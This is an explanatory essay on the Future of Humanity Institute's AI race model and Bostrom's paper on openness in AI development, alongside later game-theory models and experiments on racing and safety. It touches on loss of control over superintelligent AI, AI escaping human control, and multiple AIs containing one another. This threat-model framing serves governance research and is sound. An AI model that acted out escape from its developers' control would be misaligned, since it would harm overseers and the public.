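# The Future of Humanity Institute's papers on AI races and openness in AI development

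## The two papers and the ideas they start from

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, published two papers on how rivalry between AI developers might affect the safety of what they build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a small mathematical game in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom asks whether the world is better off when developers share their code, research and plans. One of his main worries is that sharing would make the race closer. The first paper is eight pages long and mostly algebra, while the second, originally 26 pages, is almost all prose.

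Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and directed it. It was initially set up for three years but lasted nineteen. Philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked there on human extinction, advanced AI and other questions about the long-run future. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

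Bostrom is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks from machines far more intelligent than people. Stuart Armstrong worked on how to keep AI systems under control. He had written a 2012 paper with Bostrom and their colleague Anders Sandberg on "oracle" AIs, systems confined to answering questions. Carl Shulman often wrote with Bostrom, including later work on digital minds and their place in society.

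### Reports and journal versions

The race paper, *Racing to the precipice*, came out in October 2013 as the institute's Technical Report 2013-1. The journal *AI & Society* published a version online in 2015 and in print in 2016. The journal abstract repeats the report's findings and adds the caution that the practical lessons depend on whether the results hold up in "more realistic models and analysis" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). The reference list grew from seven items to nine and includes *Superintelligence* and Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", the 1968 essay on how people can ruin a shared resource even when each person's use of it is sensible. The central results seem unchanged. *Information Hazards in AI Races* later re-examined one of them, the claim that a race is more dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, and cited the 2016 version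 for it.

Bostrom's openness paper began as Technical Report 2016-1. By 3 August 2016, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna was counting it among the main contributions to an ongoing debate about openness, on which she thought the AI safety community itself was split (Krakovna, 2016, *Clopen AI*). The journal *Global Policy* accepted the paper in November 2016 and published it in February 2017. The two versions make the same arguments in nearly identical wording. The journal version has fewer notes, 28 against 58, largely because the references moved into the text, and it opens with a box of four policy implications. The box is a little blunter than the main text. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, called the danger of a worsened race "a central concern" in the box but "one weighty consideration" in the main text.

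A footnote in both versions acknowledges comments and discussion from Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded and ran DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. They had therefore engaged with the argument before it was published, but the footnote doesn't show whether they agreed with it.

### What the race model takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues start from the idea that the first true AIs are likely to be extremely powerful. They cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about the first "ultraintelligent" machine in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who took up the idea in 2010, but they give no argument of their own. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so the first one could quickly lead to others far beyond it. If that is right, finishing first matters enormously,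 because the second team may have nothing left to win.

"Racing to the Precipice" cites Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argued in 2008 that a powerful AI could do great harm unless its designers took care over its goals. The model itself assumes only that an AI disaster is possible and that it becomes more likely as the developer skimps on precautions. A reader who finds Good's story far-fetched could still apply the model to any technology with a large reward for finishing first, a use the paper also suggests.

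Much of the argument depends on the remaining assumption, that precautions slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues build it into the scoring rule without offering evidence for it. It looks reasonable for months of testing before a launch, or for limits on what a system may do, but less so for work that makes a system both safer and more useful, such as getting it to follow instructions reliably. Every unit of safety in the game slows a team down, so the game cannot represent such work.

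### The rules of the game

There are *n* teams. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, its fixed ability to build AI, somewhere between 0 and an upper limit µ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and one team's draw has no bearing on another's. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is

*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins, which means that it builds its AI first. A second stroke of chance settles how things turn out. With probability *s* the winner's AI works safely, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level enters into this. A reckless team that loses does no harm, and a careful team that loses protects nobody.

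Since *s* runs from 0 to 1, going from no precautions to complete ones always lowers a team's score by one point. The limit µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 10, a team with capability 8 can take every precaution, score 7, and still beat a team with capability 6 that takes none. If µ is 0.5, even the most capable team possible scores −0.5 when it takes every precaution, and loses to a team with zero capability that takes none and scores 0. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, so Armstrong and colleagues treat µ as the importance of capability.

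What a team gets depends on who wins and on whether the AI is safe:

| Outcome | Payoff to the team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever the winner is | 0 |

*e* stands for enmity, which is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI so long as it works, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out. All teams have the same enmity towards one another. Each tries to maximise its expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

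With two teams this comes to a short expression. If a team chooses safety *s* and wins with probability *p*, and its rival has chosen safety *r*, the team's expected payoff is

*p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *r* · (1 − *e*)

Lowering *s* has opposing effects on the first term, because it makes a team more likely to win but makes a win worth less. When enmity is high, the second term is close to zero, so the team gains little from a careful rival's victory.

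Armstrong and colleagues analyse the game under three conditions: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every capability. The first condition sounds odd, but they argue in a footnote that organisations know what money and talent they have, but not how hard AI is or which route will lead to it, so in effect they do not know how capable they are. This seems a good description of AI research in 2013.

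The paper also lists what its model leaves out. Teams might know only roughly how capable the others are, they might hate some rivals more than others, and the race might unfold over time, whereas the model jumps straight to the end state. One could add to the list that teams in the model can't drop out or spend money to become more capable.

### Nash equilibrium

To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Consider a simplified example with invented numbers. Two teams know they have the same capability, enmity is 1, and each team must choose a safety level of either 0.9 or 0.8. The team with the lower safety level wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Each cell gives team A's expected payoff and then team B's.

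| | B chooses 0.9 | B chooses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 0.9** | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0.80 |
| **A chooses 0.8** | 0.80, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Suppose both teams start at 0.9. Each wins half the time and expects 0.45. If A alone drops to 0.8, it wins for certain and expects 0.80, so the starting point is not an equilibrium. B has the same incentive. Once both are at 0.8, neither wants to move, because a team that returned to 0.9 alone would always lose and get nothing. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0.8, even though both expect less than at the start and the chance of disaster has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

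This result depends on enmity. If *e* were 0, two teams at 0.9 would each have an expected payoff of 0.90 whoever won, and a team that cut its precautions would lower its own payoff to 0.80. Staying careful would then be an equilibrium.

If the teams in the original example could also choose 0.7, they would no longer settle at 0.8, because a team that undercut its rival again would expect 0.70 instead of 0.40. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach an equilibrium in a similar way, with each repeatedly cutting its safety a little in response to the others. How far they cut depends on µ, *e*, *n* and what the teams know. The abstract's phrase "the correct amount of safety precautions" can mislead a reader new to game theory. The amount is correct for each team only as a response to what the other teams are doing, and it may be terrible for everybody else.

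### The vocabulary of the openness paper

Bostrom wrote about openness when much AI research was already open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the source code. All four companies had released machine learning platforms under open-source licences. Staff and interns also carried ideas from one employer to the next. OpenAI, whose name refers to openness, had been founded only months earlier. Many other firms were more secretive, especially those that worked on applications, but Bostrom judged that most of the leading developers had "a high but not maximal degree of openness". To show how much more open they could be, he imagined a laboratory with cameras and microphones always on, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

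When Bostrom writes "openness" without qualification, he means releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. But he also uses the word for several things that can vary separately and by degree. A developer can be open about its data, its safety techniques, what its systems can do and when it expects further advances, or its goals and how it governs itself. It might publish its safety methods and keep its code secret, or describe its system's abilities without explaining how it works. Much of the paper depends on this distinction because Bostrom judges different kinds of openness differently.

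Bostrom judges the long-term effects by how they bear on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by such systems use them for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI would have solved the control problem but made the political problem much worse. The race model counts a "safe" AI as a success whoever owns it, apart from the losers' resentment, so it essentially includes only the control problem.

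A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a world dictatorship, but Bostrom's definition also includes a world in which many people shape the future through institutions able to settle global disputes. He treats whether a small group captures the future as a separate question, and points out that a person could consistently fear control by a small group and still want a singleton.

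Bostrom cites the race model twice, for different purposes. He first cites it when arguing that if everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be able to run AI close to the state of the art, which tightens the competition. The model cannot support that step, because it has no variable for openness and takes the number of teams and the spread of their capabilities as given. It does cover the next step, which is how teams behave once there are many of them or their capabilities are close.

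The second citation fits much better. In a note to his discussion of openness about capabilities, Bostrom says that such openness could help society foresee risks and prepare for them. He then adds that "in one simple model" more transparency about capabilities would be expected to worsen the race and make a solution to the control problem less likely, even if it revealed nothing useful for designing an AI.

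## How competition lowers safety in the race model

Bostrom took from the race model the result that transparency about capabilities would make the race worse. This result depends on how each team weighs speed against safety. Armstrong and colleagues work this out separately for each of their information conditions, but the trade-off is always the same. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has also made a disaster more likely by ε. In equilibrium, the gain from the better chance of winning equals the loss from the added risk of disaster.

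### The equilibrium in each information case

Suppose that nobody knows any capability. Every team then faces the same problem, so all of them settle on the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting *s* by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, since a small cut rarely decides the race when capabilities are spread over a wide range. Winning, as opposed to letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*. The gain from the cut is therefore ε · *se*/µ and the cost is ε/*n*. Setting them equal gives

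*s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ is larger than *en*, this comes to more than 1 and the teams simply take every precaution.

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but nobody else's, can fit its precautions to its strength. The most capable team wins in this equilibrium, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The balance of gain and cost reduces to

*e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′)

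where *s*′ is how fast safety rises with capability. It enters because stronger teams also take more precautions, which bunches the scores together and makes a small cut go further. The solution is a straight line, again with a ceiling of 1:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

Weak teams take the fewest precautions. Extra risk costs a team something only if it wins, and a weak team probably won't.

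When every capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's lead Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to go below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up stops gaining from undercutting when these are equal, which happens at

*s* = Δ/*e*

The leading team has no reason to change its level of caution, because more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake it and less caution would add risk without any benefit. Once its lead is as large as the enmity between the teams, it takes every precaution.

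Averaging 1 − *s* over all possible winners gives the overall probability of disaster:

| Information | Lower µ | Higher µ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Private | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), if µ < *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Public | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

Here *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1. A few worked cases give a sense of the sizes involved:

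| Teams | *e* | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

### Capability, enmity and the number of teams

Raising µ never increases the risk, whatever the teams know. Near µ = 0, where capability hardly counts, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, because the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

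Enmity between teams raises the risk in every case, and *Racing to the Precipice* sees more room for action on it. With two teams, µ = 2 and public information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 0.42 to 0.23. The paper suggests that rival teams could pool what they discover, combine their projects or settle on common aims, and that countries could work on trusting one another more. Teams on better terms might also make agreements that take them out of the equilibrium altogether. Sharing discoveries could backfire, because it might shrink the leader's lead as well as lower enmity, and the model has no way of linking the two.

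Adding teams usually raises the risk. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 0.60 when no team knows any team's capability, and from 0.42 to 0.67 when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5, the same change raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72 at µ = 1, but lowers it from 0.047 to 0.040 at µ = 4. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety when information is private, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The benefit is tiny in this example, and the suggested remedy is still to encourage mergers. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to stop the new teams from remembering each other's capabilities.

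Recent economic models also find that more competition usually lowers safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. If the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, each one puts in more as others join. If every laboratory adds to the hazard, each may slow down a little as others join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan's model can't be used to test the exception because its laboratories have no hidden differences in ability.

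### Does more information make the race more dangerous?

The 2013 abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The formulas support only the narrower claim that total ignorance is always the safest condition. Whether public or private information is safer depends on µ and enmity (*e*). With two teams and *e* = µ = 0.5, the risk is 0.67 with public information and 0.78 with private. If enmity stays at 0.5, public information remains safer until µ reaches about 1.67. At full enmity, the two risks are equal as long as µ is no more than 1.

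At high µ, though, public information is clearly worse. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 10, the risk is about 0.10 when capabilities are public and 0.013 when they are private. Under private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every team was weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ. Under public information, a strong leader also cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only like 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They expect to have limited influence over this, and note that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

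The results above assume that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the 2013 game with two players, which are now states, and add luck. Their decisiveness parameter *m* sets how reliably the better score wins. The odds in favour of a state that is ahead by *d* points are *e*ᵐᵈ to 1, where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 points wins about 52 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 per cent at *m* = 6 and over 99 per cent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 game.

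Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also changes how the information conditions rank by risk. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above 6. Below that, private information is riskier. Ignorance of all capabilities remains at least as safe as private information throughout, but they regard it as a lower bound on what real states know, so the comparison between private and public information is what matters in practice.

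The 2013 equilibrium explains the reversal. When capabilities are public and the lead is smaller than the enmity, the leader uses its entire lead for extra safety and ends up with the same score as the runner-up. In a race without luck, the slightest cut in safety by either side would then decide the winner. With some luck involved, a slight cut barely changes the odds, so both states quickly become more careful. States with private information usually finish further apart, and they respond more slowly as luck increases.

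Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical examples. In the late 1950s, American planners wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and quickly built up their own. The public launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed that the two countries were close in space technology and sped up the American satellite programme. The examples fit the results, but there is only one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information, and nobody has measured *m* for any of them or for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low in novel fields and high for new versions of existing technologies. If so, the 2013 warning about public capabilities becomes more relevant as AI development becomes more predictable.

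They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, each state bears less of the consequences of its own safety level, so both take more risks.

### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in the 2013 game choose once and never find out what the others chose. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

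Whether the firms race or pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, either can happen. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the top speed (*g* = 0.5), the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

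In most of this middle range, the firms can keep each other pacing by threat. Each paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever after any breach. But if a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a lag of *L*, a cheat can race unseen for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If safety advances at half speed and the lag is six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed development. Beyond some critical lag, the temptation to cheat is too strong and pacing breaks down. The lag makes no difference when the hazard is low, because pacing fails anyway, or when it is very high, because firms then have enough reason to pace.

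Hidden capabilities are dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model but protective in much of the 2013 game. Both results can hold because the players learn different things. A 2013 team that learns how capable its rival is can only adjust its own precautions, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond to it, which makes restraint worth trying. In practice, a laboratory that discloses its latest system's abilities reveals both how strong it is and whether it has been racing, so a regulator can't predict the effect of disclosure from either model alone.

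Faster monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but cannot restart, and that suspect their rival might never stop. With slow monitoring, both firms may race until disaster is certain. Somewhat faster monitoring can make matters worse at middling levels of trust, because each firm would like to wait until it sees the other stop, and an equilibrium in which both stop at once can disappear. That equilibrium returns when monitoring is fast enough.

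### How bad a disaster is

In the 2013 game, a disaster is never worse for a team than a rival's safe success. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) think this understates how bad losing control of a superintelligent AI could be. In their model, disaster has a payoff of −*C*, where *C* has no upper limit, and a state loses *W* when its rival wins safely.

This differs less from the 2013 model than they suggest. Adding *C* to every payoff and then dividing by 1 + *C* changes nobody's choices. The payoffs become 1 for winning, 0 for disaster and 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*) for a rival's success, which is the 2013 scale with *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). A state that bitterly resents its rival (*W* = 1) but puts *C* at 4 therefore has the same incentives as a 2013 team with enmity of only 0.2. The 2013 model could already represent great fear of disaster, as low enmity. Convincing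 rivals that a disaster would be terrible should therefore make them more careful even if they go on hating each other, a remedy missing from the 2013 list.

The new results come mainly from two other changes. Roussel and colleagues include luck, and they let each state choose only between pausing, with complete safety, and racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Take two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and a fairly decisive race (equivalent to *m* = 10). Their formulas then give these outcomes:

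- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is higher still, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If one state leads by 0.2, there is also a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up.

These figures make a moratorium look better than it would be in practice. When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, with no risk, so each gives up only a possible advantage by pausing. A real moratorium might mean that nobody gets the technology for decades. The 2013 game also has no outcome in which nobody builds AI. This omission matters because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical market size, firms race even when they expect success to leave them worse off.

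### People and language models in a race game

Equilibrium calculations describe players who reason perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a two-player race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved their company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback, which became more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

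The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60 per cent as at 90, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players tended to copy each other. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the full analysis, the effect is barely statistically significant when the researchers account for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when they don't (*p* = 0.11), and it applies to players who had just chosen Safe.

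The experiment offers some evidence that people respond to a rival's last move, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models do but the teams in the 2013 game cannot. It cannot show that competition itself lowers safety, because it had no comparison group of players without a rival. It also doesn't test the 2013 equilibrium, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the 2013 game hurts everyone.

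In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

It is doubtful how much of this is strategy. Pham and colleagues also tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. A model can therefore produce plausible moves without following the race. Matching the human average is also little evidence of strategy. GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54 per cent, but about half of its games fitted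 none of the eleven common patterns of play that the researchers identified, all of which appeared among the human players.

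## What openness does to a race

In the 2013 game, the size of the leading team's lead is random. Real developers can partly control it, because a laboratory that publishes its algorithms and code gives away some of its lead. Bostrom considers this the main long-run danger of openness, although he favours almost any kind of openness in the near term.

Bostrom's near-term case for openness starts from the fact that one person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's. Publishing existing work therefore lets more people use the best techniques at little extra cost. He expects the gain to be small, since so much AI research was already public.

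Over a longer period, openness might weaken the motive to do research, because a firm earns less from ideas it can't keep to itself. But a firm that publishes still has a head start while others copy its work, and it can more easily hire talented researchers, who like employers that let them publish. Bostrom can't tell whether a law or norm that pushed every developer towards openness would speed AI up or slow it down. He thinks a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would probably be good on balance. He bases this largely on the record of earlier technologies, which is weak evidence about machines that could outdo people at everything.

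### Why sharing could make AI less safe

Bostrom's main long-term argument has four steps:

1. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will be close to the state of the art, and the leader's advantage will be smaller.
2. Making a very advanced AI safe may take extra time at the end, or may make the system less capable.
3. A leader with a small advantage cannot accept either cost without falling behind.
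4. If many rivals are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

His example is a control method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is fully working. A developer nine months ahead of its nearest rival can do this work and still finish three months ahead. If openness has cut its lead to three months, a rival that skips the work finishes first, and the careful developer may lose its influence over what happens next.

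Making an AI safe could also handicap it permanently. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could put up with this for a while and use the time to look for a safe design that was just as fast, or to bring about a worldwide agreement against the unsafe kind.

The argument depends heavily on its second step, which Bostrom presents only as a possibility. If researchers can work out control methods in advance and apply them to any system, the leader doesn't need to pause and a narrow lead does less harm. The first step matters less if the leader is ahead mostly because it owns more chips, since it keeps that advantage when algorithms are published. Even with a long lead, a developer that doubts the danger may not use the time to be careful.

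Openness might also bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Bostrom thinks further openness would help safety research less than other research, because safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. He gives these considerations less weight than the closeness of the race because he expects openness to speed up AI development only modestly.

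### The benefits Bostrom grants

A closer race makes it less likely that one developer will get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agrees that it counts in favour of openness, but he also describes a case where openness would help a small group take control.

Bostrom uses a toy model in which building an AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher finds each idea at a constant rate. To illustrate his formula with numbers that are not his, suppose a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any given idea in the time available. A group of ten then has a 63 per cent chance. If the AI needs five ideas and the researcher and the group must each find all of them independently, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of the five are already public, it is only 6.6 times as likely.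 So if computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness gives a few people working on their own a much better chance. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever can afford the most of it, usually existing governments and large companies.

Openness also lets outsiders examine a developer's safety work. But they could help make the system more capable too, so this is an advantage only if safety gains more from their help. Bostrom suggests that it might, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether those systems are safe, which leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety than insiders do, since they share in its benefits but don't profit from the company's success.

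An evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems, described the difficulty of working without such openness in a July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI, METR had to justify each question in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small team at METR could discuss all of it. When the team could finally talk to a wider range of colleagues, many new considerations came up. This is one evaluator's account, but it suggests that a few outsiders bound by confidentiality are a poor substitute for many who can talk freely.

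Openness about capabilities would help society prepare. It would also make it easier for a government to take over a leading project, because officials could see when and where to step in, but openness about code would make a takeover harder, because a project that had already published its work would have less to seize.

Finally, a lasting habit of sharing could reduce rivalry, because developers who expect to benefit from AI even if someone else builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety. They should also find it easier to cooperate.

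### Many AIs instead of one

Bostrom is skeptical of some people's hope that openness would produce many AIs of similar strength, so that if one escaped human control the others could contain it. The other AIs might not be on humanity's side. He points out that early modern humans also competed with one another, which did little to help the other hominid species around them. Openness may also lead laboratories to build on the same code, so their systems could all have the same flaw. Even simple programs can interact disastrously, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the American stock market.

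If having several AIs did help, a single developer could build them all and more easily keep them evenly matched. In Bostrom's most favourable picture of openness here, AIs with different goals compete for human customers, much as companies do. But companies compete under laws that a state enforces. Without a state strong enough to restrain the AIs, he thinks people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by attaching themselves to a strong power.

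He also worries that a closer race would make a singleton less likely. If some future technology makes destruction easy and defence difficult, the danger grows with the number of independent powers that have it. Those powers might be able to agree on controls only if there are few of them.

### Existing people and future generations

Bostrom thinks a closer race is negative overall if future generations count as much as people alive now. A disaster that ended humanity would prevent all those generations from existing, and getting the benefits of AI a few years earlier could hardly make up for that.

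For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, however, faster development can be worth some risk. Almost 1 per cent of them die each year, and a superintelligent AI might greatly extend the lives of the rest. If we crudely assume that it would end those deaths, a year's delay would mean about as many expected deaths among them as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a disaster that kills everyone.

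On this view, a closer race is also attractive because more people would probably share in the benefits. The future economy could be so rich that even a small share would give a person nearly everything money can buy, so getting some share would matter far more to each person than getting a large one. Bostrom concludes only that wanting a closer race is "more plausible" on this view, since a disaster would also kill the people alive today.

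### Verdicts on each kind of openness

These arguments apply mostly to science and code. Bostrom's verdicts on other kinds of openness are often more favourable:

| What the developer shares | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and knowledge of risks | Good, if it reveals little else | Other developers can use them and outsiders can improve them |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | It helps projects with widely shared goals and builds trust |
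| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare better, but the race may get worse |
| Science and source code | Depends on timing | Early release has lower costs, while late release may prevent a pause |
| Data | Much like code | Privacy matters too, and many data sets have only one use |

The condition on sharing safety methods may be hard to meet. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies, predicts that most research will mix safety and capability work. It proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 per cent, on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its AI would bear the full cost but share the gains with its competitors, so regulators would have less need to judge which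 research was really about safety. However, companies might keep their best code out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less useful.

Krakovna suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines a system's goal and hold back the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge the goal without being able to run the system. This would reveal much less about a modern language model, because its behaviour depends on its training and nobody can read its goals from a few lines of code.

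Bostrom wants developers to go beyond disclosing their goals and governance by giving each other a stake in success. They could own shares in one another, set up joint research projects, or pledge to develop advanced AI only for the common good. A neutral third party could monitor their progress and help settle disputes.

Together, the results from Fudenberg and Koh and from Emery-Xu and colleagues support Bostrom's mixed verdict on openness about capabilities. Bostrom also leaves open who should be told. Some people would rather inform experts first, to avoid a heated public argument like Europe's over genetically modified crops, while others think too much is at stake to leave the matter to programmers, executives and officials.

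### Starting open and closing later

If dangerous AI is still far off, most of what a developer publishes now would have spread by the final stage of the race anyway, so publishing it early does little to narrow the gap between competitors at that stage. A project could enjoy the near-term benefits of openness and become secretive once its work was dangerous.

Rivals can foresee this, however, so a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI is reassuring only if the developer can't go back on it when its secrets become most valuable. A developer that binds itself to stay open may win others' trust, but Bostrom sees no way for it to do so and also protect the lead that would let it pause. He still thinks early openness may appeal to people who oppose openness later, because its drawbacks are smaller at that stage. But he adds in a note that going from closed to open may be easier than the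 reverse, in which case a project that starts open gives up a valuable choice.

Sharing discoveries with one rival, on conditions, could be more credible than publishing them to the world. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a particular technology. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that forgo nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Paying the laggard to stay out may not work, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. But a laggard that receives knowledge can still rejoin the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

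When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The leader also needs something left to withhold, so the bargain fails if the leader has already published everything.

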